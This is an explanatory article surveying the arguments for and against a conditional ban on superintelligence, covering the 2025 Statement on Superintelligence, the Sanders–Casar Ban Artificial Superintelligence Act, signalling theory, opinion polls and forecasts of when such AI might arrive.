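# Objections to conditional bans on superintelligence development

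## What would a conditional ban on superintelligence forbid, and who objects to it?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, including persuasion and political strategy as well as mathematics and programming. Many leading AI companies openly aim to build it. Since late 2025, a growing number of scientists, politicians and campaigners have argued that governments should forbid its development. Most opposition stems from fear of loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The best-known proposal is a conditional ban, which would prohibit development until stated conditions are met.

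### The statement of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once there is "strong public buy-in" and a broad consensus among scientists that developers can build it safely and keep it under control.

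The statement's short preamble defines its target as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the newsletter writer thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement), reprints the preamble in full. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which carries a later web date than the launch, defines the target more loosely, as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A system could meet that definition and still be poor at many things. The signatures appear below the preamble's stricter version. The statement's purpose, according to the preamble, is to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, meaning that everyone knows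 this, knows that others know it, and so on.

The sentence names no country, agency or penalty. It has no trigger, meaning the capability, activity or amount of computing at which a ban begins to apply. It also doesn't say who would judge whether scientists agree or the public has been persuaded. Two signatories read it narrowly. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. thezvi reads it as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of directly causing superintelligence, but not ordinary AI.

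He also pointed out that the loudest critics did not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so on their own forecast a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development in that time. This was a fair reply in 2025, but it is weaker now. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reported that when OpenAI released its model Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across intellectual tasks). If Brockman is anywhere near right, even a narrow reading of the ban may soon affect work that companies are doing.

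The number of signatures grew quickly. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) gave more than 700 at the launch on 22 October, and the Future of Life Institute claimed more than 15,000 later that day. Within days, thezvi saw 32,214. The institute's October newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, has "almost 65,000" in its text, which the headline rounds up. The early signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. By the time of the newsletter, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had also signed.

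Alongside the statement, the institute released a US poll in which 64% of respondents said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. From that 5%, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, since a person can reject unregulated development and still want superintelligence under rules.

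### A statement, a law and an agreement

Much of the argument over "the ban" goes astray because the people arguing have different instruments in mind.

A public statement binds nobody. Its effect, if it has one, runs through what readers come to believe about each other's views.

A national law binds people and companies within one country's reach. It needs definitions that a court can apply, a trigger, an agency and penalties, all of which the 2025 sentence leaves out. On its own, it is a unilateral ban, which leaves other countries free to build superintelligence.

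An international agreement binds states, so it needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others are complying. Several groups have drafted such agreements, but the 2025 statement is not one and does not mention a treaty. Campaigners sometimes use public statements to call for international agreements. A month before the 2025 statement, AFP noted, AI researchers and industry workers published a letter during the UN General Assembly urging governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026.

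Dean Ball's criticism shows how easily the three are confused. Ball is an American policy analyst who worked on AI policy in the White House in 2025 and writes the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*. He has made several of the arguments against the statement. In thezvi's account, he objected that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". Ball argued that somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible unless there is worldwide coordination, and that such coordination would create a global body with essentially unchecked power. Both arguments are about an international agreement, so they count against the statement only if signing it commits a person to that kind of agreement, which its defenders deny.

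A ban on superintelligence also differs from a pause on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A pause stops work that companies are doing today. The institute called for one in a 2023 letter, which sought a halt of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. A ban on superintelligence applies to more advanced systems than a pause does and, on paper, leaves all other AI development legal. The 2025 signatories say repeatedly that they want AI tools for medicine, energy and science. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, nonetheless called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

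He had less reason for the label than he would have had in 2023, though the two measures can converge. Some safety researchers think the real danger lies in a precursor, a capability short of superintelligence that leads to it. The usual example is automated AI research, because it could set off recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. A ban that also covered precursors would restrict work that laboratories are doing now, and in practice would begin to look like a pause.

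### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, the day of Astra's release. Axios described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate as S.5493 on 23 September. Casar introduced the House version, H.R.10538, on 24 September, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

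The Act contains a permanent ban on superintelligence as well as a pause. The ban covers developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing such systems, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Its definition of superintelligence is wider than the 2025 statement's and includes AI able to destroy or disempower humanity.

The pause applies to "advanced" AI. In the House bill, it covers models trained using at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust each year. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. The pause would end once the department is fully staffed and has issued its safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment.

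The cabinet-level department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and, if someone did build a superintelligence, supervise its destruction. It could order companies to disconnect a system from the internet or disable it. Individuals who recklessly break certain provisions would face fines and up to 20 years in prison, and The Standard also reports a ten-year exclusion from the AI industry for others. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, the sponsors promise a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Tom's Guide lists the corporate penalties as loss of authorisation to operate and forfeiture of assets and intellectual property tied to a violation. The Act would also make it US policy to seek agreements that prevent superintelligence everywhere,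 but the ban would be unilateral until such agreements were reached.

In September, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The White House was hostile too. Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms. On 2 December Sanders declared AI a national emergency on the Senate floor, though only the president has that power, and no vote followed. Gioino (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that the bill had not moved since the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, and that Sanders would reintroduce it in January.

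Sanders will have more allies. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, wants the ban and the pause at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1", and Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, has backed similar proposals (Curi, 2026, *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*). With a majority, Democrats can decide which bills come to a vote, but Trump can still veto them. Sanders's bill also went to a different committee from the one he expects to chair (health, education, labor and pensions).

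Strictly speaking, only the Act's pause is conditional. Its ban on superintelligence has no lifting conditions, although a later Congress could repeal it like any other law. The pause would lift once a department is staffed and a set of rules is in place, with no test of scientific or public opinion like the one in the statement. Objections to one text therefore do not carry over to the other. The objection that scientists will never agree that superintelligence is safe applies to the statement but not to the Act, whose ban does not depend on such agreement. Complaints about the Act's computing threshold, prison terms or new department do not apply to the statement, which includes none of them.

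Ball objects more to a conditional ban than to an unconditional one. In the exchange that thezvi collected, he wrote that he would have stayed silent if the statement had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He was worried by the "until proven safe" part because he could not see how existing research would proceed under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, was surprised because he had thought the conditions were a concession to people like Ball. thezvi doubted that Ball would have stayed silent.

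### The objectors

AI developers have the most to lose from a ban. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). His reasons were the danger that authoritarian states build AI first, the benefits of AI, and his belief that companies can build it safely. He also argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so whether to build it is only part of the question. His position is close to the responsible-builder-first argument, which claims that superintelligence is coming anyway and the most careful developers should reach it first.

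That day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different approach, in which shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people would loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that their post did not say where the first limit should be or who would check it. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not share their companies' position and have endorsed the Sanders bill.

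Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible and see regulation as the larger danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, agrees that a superintelligence beyond human control is a legitimate worry but thinks companies such as Anthropic exaggerate it to win rules that shut out competitors. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), a partisan and admiring piece, quotes his prediction that "China's gonna win" under a system of government tests before release. He was criticizing that system rather than a ban, which would be stricter.

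National-security critics object mainly that if the United States stops and China does not, the United States will have given away a decisive technology. The Associated Press called this one of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions. It does not represent everyone in the security world, since Mullen and Rice both signed the statement.

Sceptics about the technology doubt that superintelligence is near, or even possible. Some regard talk of doom as advertising for the AI industry and would rather lawmakers dealt with the harm AI does now. The groups of objectors overlap. Krishnan, for example, attacked the statement as an attempt to stop AI and also doesn't expect superintelligence any time soon.

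Finally, some safety advocates find the ban too weak. They agree with its aim but fear that a prohibition that begins only at superintelligence will come too late, or that a statement with no mechanism to implement it will change nothing. Some of them signed the statement anyway. According to thezvi, Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supported it even though he would have written it differently.

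Each of the main objections goes after a particular part of a ban.

| Part of the ban | Objection | Who mostly presses it |
|---|---|---|
| The signature | A call with no plan behind it is empty, or hides a plan the signatories would dislike | Ball, Krishnan |
| The timing | Superintelligence is distant or impossible, so a ban is premature | Sceptics |
| The target | No definition is tight enough to spare useful AI | Developers, accelerationists |
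| The trigger | A ban that starts at superintelligence leaves its precursors legal | Safety advocates |
| The lifting conditions | Nobody could ever meet them, and the wait would cost lives and wealth | Ball, accelerationists |
| Rival countries | A unilateral ban hands the lead to China | National-security voices, developers |
| Checking | No state could be sure that the others were keeping the ban | National-security voices |
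| Enforcement | A body strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban would itself be dangerous | Ball |
| The alternative | Careful developers, working under rules, would be safer than a ban | Developers |

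## Does it mean anything to sign a call for a ban?

Most people who signed the 2025 statement don't build AI. Signing placed no duty on them, and they lose nothing if the ban fails or does harm. Critics conclude that the signatures carry almost no information. Dean Ball's remark that a workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign" adds to the objection by suggesting that people signed only because the statement left out enforcement. The objection applies only to the statement, because a law or treaty imposes burdens on somebody.

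The economist Michael Spence supplied the theory behind this complaint in a 1973 paper on the job market. An employer cannot see how able an applicant is, but a degree can be evidence of ability, even if it taught the applicant nothing useful, provided that less able people find it harder to get. Signing a web page takes almost no effort, both for someone who would give up a career to stop superintelligence and for someone who will have forgotten the matter by evening, so by Spence's test a signature doesn't distinguish between them.

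### When costless words still inform

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk, a message that requires no sacrifice or commitment from its sender, can still inform if speaker and listener want similar enough things. Suppose, following their standard example, that the danger of a technology lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An expert knows the value, but a legislator does not. The legislator wants a level of caution equal to the danger, while the expert always wants 0.1 more.

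The expert can't credibly report an exact danger, because he would inflate the number and the legislator would discount it. But he can credibly say "low" if the danger is under 0.3 and "high" if it is over. The legislator then sets caution at the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. The expert has no reason to lie. At a danger of exactly 0.3, he wants caution of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. Above or below 0.3, the honest answer brings caution closer to the level he wants. If he wants caution to exceed the danger by 0.25 or more, even "low" and "high" stop being credible, and the legislator should ignore him.

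A legislator can learn from a one-sentence statement that informed people think the danger is high, but not how high. How much she can learn from a signature depends on what the signatory would gain by exaggerating. Campaign groups can benefit from alarm. The head of an AI company would normally prefer a calm public, so his warning should count for more, unless he hopes for rules that hurt his competitors, as David Sacks suspects.

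Public messages that require no sacrifice from the sender can also create common knowledge, as the political scientist Michael Chwe described in *Rational Ritual* (2001). Some actions are worthwhile only if others join in, so a person needs common knowledge, meaning that she knows what the others want and that they know what she wants. Chwe explained public ceremonies and Super Bowl advertisements this way, since everyone watching knows that everyone else is watching.

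Suppose five legislators all privately favour a ban, which passes if at least three of them publicly support it. If it passes, each public supporter gains 2. A legislator who declares support with fewer than two allies loses 1 through lost donations and attack ads. Staying silent brings no gain or loss, so declaring support is worthwhile only if the chance of having at least two allies is above one in three. But each legislator believes that any given colleague has only a 20% chance of sharing her view, so she puts the chance that at least two of the other four do at about 18%. All five therefore stay silent, and the ban fails even though they all want it.

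Now suppose a pollster tells each of them, in private, that the other four agree with her. Each still stays silent, because she assumes that her colleagues don't know what the others think and will stay silent themselves. If the five sign a public statement instead, each learns what the others want and knows that they have learned the same about her. Speaking out is now a reasonable bet for all of them, even though signing required no sacrifice and changed nobody's payoffs. But all five will still stay silent if each expects the others to lose their nerve.

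The signatures in this example are believable because signing would help the ban pass, so a legislator who opposed it would not sign. The assumption that opponents would not sign is the weakest part. If voters favor a ban, a politician can sign to please them and then let the bill die in committee.

### A value before a plan

Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter *Astral Codex Ten*, answered Ball with an argument similar to Chwe's. In thezvi's summary, Alexander defended stating a value before anyone knows how to achieve it, so that people first make it common knowledge that they care and then develop specific plans. He questioned Ball's assumptions about how a ban would work and asked why even Ball's version would be worse than doing nothing. Ball accepted an analogy with the abolition of slavery, but only for an unconditional ban, and said that Alexander's description sounded like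 a different policy from the one the statement suggested.

Max Tegmark drew a parallel with child labour, arguing that people rightly called for a ban on it before they had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice, and that he and Tegmark disagree about what intelligence is. Ball prefers practical, incremental work. thezvi favours such work too, but doubts it will be enough and sees no reason for it to crowd out a public statement. He also denies that anyone who opposes building superintelligence at the first opportunity is thereby endorsing a world authority to stop it.

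Ball suspected that signatories had agreed to different things, and his debate with Tegmark, transcribed in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, gave that some support. Asked how a law could define superintelligence, Tegmark said that it wouldn't have to. Companies would instead have to satisfy independent experts that a powerful system was under control, much as drug makers satisfy the Food and Drug Administration. Ball answered that this was a licensing regime rather than a ban. He had a point, since nobody could tell from the statement's one sentence that its chief organiser had licensing in mind. But Tegmark's answer also undercuts Ball's reading, because a domestic licensing agency is very different from the unchecked global body that Ball had warned about.

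thezvi later turned the demand for a plan around. In *AI 140 trying to hold the line*, he mocked critics who say that nobody may oppose superintelligence without knowing how to stop it safely, and who would therefore let companies build it without knowing how to do that safely. This is a fair hit on anyone who treats inaction as the safe default. It doesn't settle what a signature commits a person to.

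Some people who want a ban still won't sign a call for one. Ishual and co-authors, in *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, circulated a short statement among technical safety researchers, mostly outside the leading AI companies. Some who agreed with it declined to sign because they disliked an ambiguous word, preferred their own phrasing, didn't want to stand out or wanted to save their political capital for later. Most of them would have signed if doing so had no downside, but for a researcher with a professional reputation it evidently does.

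Ishual and co-authors reply that staying silent also does harm, because each missing name strengthens the public's impression that few experts want a ban. For those afraid of being alone, they suggest a conditional signature that takes effect only once enough peers have signed. This would solve the five legislators' problem. They also say that signing a general call does not commit anyone to every conceivable ban. That reassures hesitant researchers, but it is also what Ball complains about, since a reader learns less from a signature when the commitment is looser.

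A signature means more when the person has turned down similar requests. thezvi refused to sign the pause letter of March 2023, which he thought deeply flawed, but signed the 2025 statement. Continuations' *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence* explains why a couple who had also held back from earlier appeals for a pause signed this one. They had been funding research on the risk for several years, so their support went beyond signing.

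### What the pollsters asked

The Future of Life Institute's poll was meant to show that the public agreed with the signatories. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm surveyed 2,000 US adults online from 29 September to 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that proponents expect enormous benefits, that critics warn of extreme risks, and that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

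The 64% figure combines two answers that Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported separately. Of the respondents, 30% said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34% would allow it only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe. The total is a fair measure of opposition to building it now, but it overstates support for the statement's conditions for lifting the ban, since nearly half of those counted would never lift it.

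The 5% figure has a similar problem. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes these respondents as supporters of "the status quo of fast, unregulated development", but they chose "as quickly as possible". Bryson Gillette put 16% in a wider group that also includes people who want development to go through normal business processes, and development through those processes describes the industry of 2025 at least as well. Supporters of the status quo were therefore still a small minority, but closer to 16% than to 5%.

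Opposition was more common among respondents who knew more about AI, so ignorance doesn't explain it. Of those who scored high on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72% gave one of the two restrictive answers, compared with 49% of low scorers.

Independent pollsters have mostly asked about speed or a pause. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported an Associated Press-NORC survey in which 64% said AI was developing too fast. This matches the institute's figure only by coincidence. A person can want AI to slow down without wanting to ban anything. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% favoured independent safety standards. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

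The research firm Public First came closer to asking about a ban in a September 2026 poll of 2,064 adults for Politico. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks and 31% wanted it to continue. Support for a pause was well below the institute's 64%, but a pause on AI development would restrict much more than a ban on superintelligence, so some people could consistently reject a pause and support the statement.

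Answers also depend on which alternatives a poll offers. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that polls on AI safety, gave 1,007 likely voters a series of forced choices. According to its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), respondents preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban by 66% to 21%. The ban in these questions would have barred any system more powerful than today's, which again makes it more like a pause. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled, which is close to the statement's first condition.

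The Sanders bill polls well when the question doesn't include a rival policy. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported a Data for Progress survey of more than 1,300 likely voters, which found 68% in favour and 25% opposed. Even among Republicans, 63% supported it. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* described an earlier YouGov poll of 1,118 people, in which 63% wanted regulation that would actively prevent superintelligence.

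These polls suggest that most Americans want proof that superintelligence can be controlled before it is developed, and that many would accept strict standards to get that proof. A politician who signs a call for a ban therefore runs little risk with voters, so her signature is weaker evidence of how she would vote.

### The letters of 2023

Elon Musk and many others signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* counts more than 33,700 signatories and calls them all experts, but that label is too broad because members of the public could sign.

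No leading laboratory announced a pause in response. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year, and it went on to build the Grok models. This is a strong example for critics of open letters. Musk may have been sincere if, as with the silent legislators, he wanted everyone to stop together and saw no point in stopping alone. Even so, anyone who had used his signature to predict what he would do next would have been wrong.

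The letter may also have hurt other people who wanted caution, even if signing it did the signatories no harm. thezvi was glad at first that the letter existed but now calls that reaction a mistake. He thinks opponents have used it ever since to mock anyone who worries about future AI, assuming that such a person must have wanted a pause in 2023.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, signed it, and their companies have all built far more powerful models since. They broke no promise, because the statement did not call for anyone to stop. The center later said it had wanted to establish a consensus about the risks, whereas the March letter had called for a specific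 policy on a clear schedule.

The signatures on the May statement have proved to be good evidence of what these men believed, but not of whether they would slow down. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it is unclear whether its institutions are mature enough to use it. In September 2026, according to Global News, he said at a security briefing that badly managed AI could be a risk "to humanity as a whole". He continued to build AI throughout this period.

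The 2025 statement goes further than the extinction statement by calling for a prohibition. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the extinction statement but were not among the prominent names announced with the 2025 one. Hinton and Bengio signed both. A prohibition would stop work that the three executives lead, so they would have had more to give up by signing, and Spence's theory predicts that the two groups would differ on this statement. An actor or a retired politician would give up about the same by signing either text.

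It is harder to establish whether any of this moves legislators. The Center for AI Safety argues that critics used to dismiss the idea of superintelligence for its lack of mainstream scientific and public support, and that the breadth of the 2025 coalition makes this harder to do. Global News reported that when Sanders presented his bill, he appealed to that kind of support, saying "Scientists have been clear" that AI is an existential threat. This shows a senator using expert opinion as political cover, as defenders of public statements had hoped, but it doesn't prove that the statement led to the bill.

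### Signals that cost more

Some people have risked more than they would by adding their name to a web page. In September 2026, two employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Sanders bill by name. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, argued that nobody should gamble on a technology that might turn out either very well or very badly. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thought that the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Global News noted that Scholz was not speaking for his employer. The bill would halt much of their employers' most advanced work and could destroy a company that broke it. By endorsing it, both men risked their standing at work, their chances of promotion and possibly their jobs, which someone indifferent to the bill would have had little reason to do.

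Employees of AI companies also published a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026. Signing with colleagues is safer than speaking alone, because an employer can't easily single out one person from a long list. But it still exposes signatories to managers and future employers in a way that signing a celebrity petition does not. A call to pace development is a weaker demand than a ban, so signing the letter doesn't imply support for the Act.

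Jacob Coxon gave up more when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. NDTV reported that month that he left before his equity had vested, so he lost money as well as a job. Alex Turner, who had left his job as a research scientist at Google DeepMind in June, publicly agreed with him. Common Dreams reported that Jonathan Richard Schwarz left DeepMind after seven years and turned down offers from other AI companies.

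Other researchers spoke up and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at above 10%, but called the risk from present models low. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the current pace "frankly terrifying" and said that no single company or country could solve the problem. Hubinger's decision to stay is weak evidence either way about his sincerity, because he works on making AI safe and may reasonably think he lowers the risk more from inside. Coxon's resignation is strong evidence that he means what he says about the danger, but it doesn't show whether he thinks a ban would work.

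These people may be sincere and still be wrong, and they are not a random sample of their profession. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 52% of respondents who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, a higher share than in any other listed group, though the approach they supported most was slow, heavily regulated development.

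## Is it too early to ban a technology that may be distant or impossible?

Coxon and the other researchers who gave up jobs at AI companies may sincerely fear something that will never exist. Sceptics who call a ban premature variously claim that superintelligence is impossible or a muddled idea, that it is possible but far off, that it will be weaker than people fear, or that talk of it distracts from present harms and advertises the companies. These claims lead to different conclusions about a ban. It would be pointless if superintelligence is impossible, but if superintelligence is decades away, a ban would only be early, which may be the best time to pass it.

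### Could it exist at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists who reject the label of AI sceptics, dispute the idea of superintelligence itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI with electricity and the internet and expected it to transform the economy over decades. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they called superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined".

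"AI as Normal Technology" argues that people owe their abilities mostly to their tools, including AI, and much less to biology. As AI improves, so do the people using it, so the standard for "outperforming all humans" keeps rising. AI has far surpassed people at chess, where massive calculation gives a decisive advantage, but the paper argues that few real-world tasks are like chess. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If either prediction fails, that could prove the argument wrong.

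Scott Alexander replied that humans did not evolve to win forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think they are close to the best possible score. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that their claim wasn't about brains. Some uncertainty about an election is unavoidable, and they think skilled teams with simple tools can already remove nearly all of the rest.

The persuasion prediction now looks doubtful. The preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity is not clearly against the giver's interests, so the prediction may still hold if read strictly. The broader argument behind the prediction offers little reassurance about AI going wrong if people can keep up with an AI system only by using AI themselves.

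The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote in November 2026, according to Common Dreams, that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming". Dean Ball opposes a ban but disagrees with her. He knows of no law of physics that makes human intelligence the limit, and he strongly suspects that people will build something smarter within a decade.

### How far off is it?

In Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, called large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Two months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence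 Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes LeCun's reply that no car can yet drive itself everywhere without human help, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to an eight-year-old.

This is a good answer to Musk, because superintelligence, as the 2025 statement defines it, must be better than people at essentially all cognitive tasks, and learning quickly from little experience is surely one of them. The argument is a weaker reason to think superintelligence is distant, since we can't tell from today's gaps how long they will last. Even Narayanan, who is himself a doubter, rejects the maxim that tasks easy for people are hard for machines. He called it "neither true nor useful" in a January 2026 essay listed on Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance*.

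Forecasters disagree widely, partly because they answer different questions. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for the research group AI Impacts in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting contests) for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast, keeps a running estimate.

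| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Milestone | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' researchers | Autumn 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers, if nothing badly disrupts science | 50% chance by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
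| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | July 2026 | AI passes a set of tests that include a robotics task | October 2032 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | AI passes an easier set of tests | August 2028 |

None of these milestones is quite superintelligence, though AI Impacts' comes close. The 2050 estimate also assumes that the milestone will be reached at all, and gives an even chance of reaching it by then if so. The institute's experts gave a median 80% chance that most of their panel would agree before 2100 that it had been reached, which implies only about a 40% chance by 2050. But the institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The forecast from Metaculus users has hardly changed.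 The host of the debate in Shapira quoted 2033 from the site in late 2025.

Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published a bolder scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In it, companies build superintelligence by the end of 2027. Later that year, Kokotajlo said events were moving more slowly than in the scenario and put his own estimate around 2030. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) found that the length of tasks AI can handle was doubling about every four months.

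METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a person would need for a task that AI completes in half of its attempts. In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) reported that this length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours in early 2026. He also reported that Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, thought 100 hours by the end of 2026 was not unreasonable. METR may be unable to confirm whether AI reaches that length, because it said in May that its tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours.

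These figures are evidence against predictions that progress would stall. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the field's best-known critics, wrote a March 2022 essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. If he meant a wall in what AI can do, he was wrong. But he also complained that the systems were unreliable, and a measure based on a 50% success rate doesn't answer that complaint. In September 2026, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*, he denied that OpenAI's Astra was artificial general intelligence, and that denial still stands.

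Optimists have a poor record too. In the interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Mounk recalls that someone now famous in Silicon Valley promised in 2017 that robots would be building skyscrapers within 18 months. Narayanan's prediction that AI will transform the economy over decades has not been proven wrong, but two years is too short to test it. In August 2026, he and Kapoor published two case studies in which AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research.

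### What the developers say

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as saying that the remaining gaps "are no longer intelligence" but specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. He found it hard to imagine people controlling unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are. He also called it lazy for the industry to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that making it safe is the only problem.

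Wang took the Riemann proof as the clearest sign of change. According to The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI*, he considers AI research far less demanding than proving the Riemann Hypothesis and expects AI to automate that research. The paper cites a Scientific American report that independent mathematicians think the proof is almost certainly valid. Wang's inference about AI research is less secure, because mathematicians can check a proof line by line, whereas AI researchers have to choose which questions to ask and wait for experiments to run.

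Wang is more specific than his employer was a year earlier. Zuckerberg (2025), in *Zuckerberg Promotes Superintelligence at Meta*, said that superintelligence was "now in sight", but the product he described would help people achieve their goals and be better friends, partly through Meta's glasses. That could fall far short of the system in the 2025 statement. Ball made a similar point in his debate with Max Tegmark, telling him to choose between complaining that executives use the word loosely and citing Sam Altman's talk of superintelligence within a thousand days.

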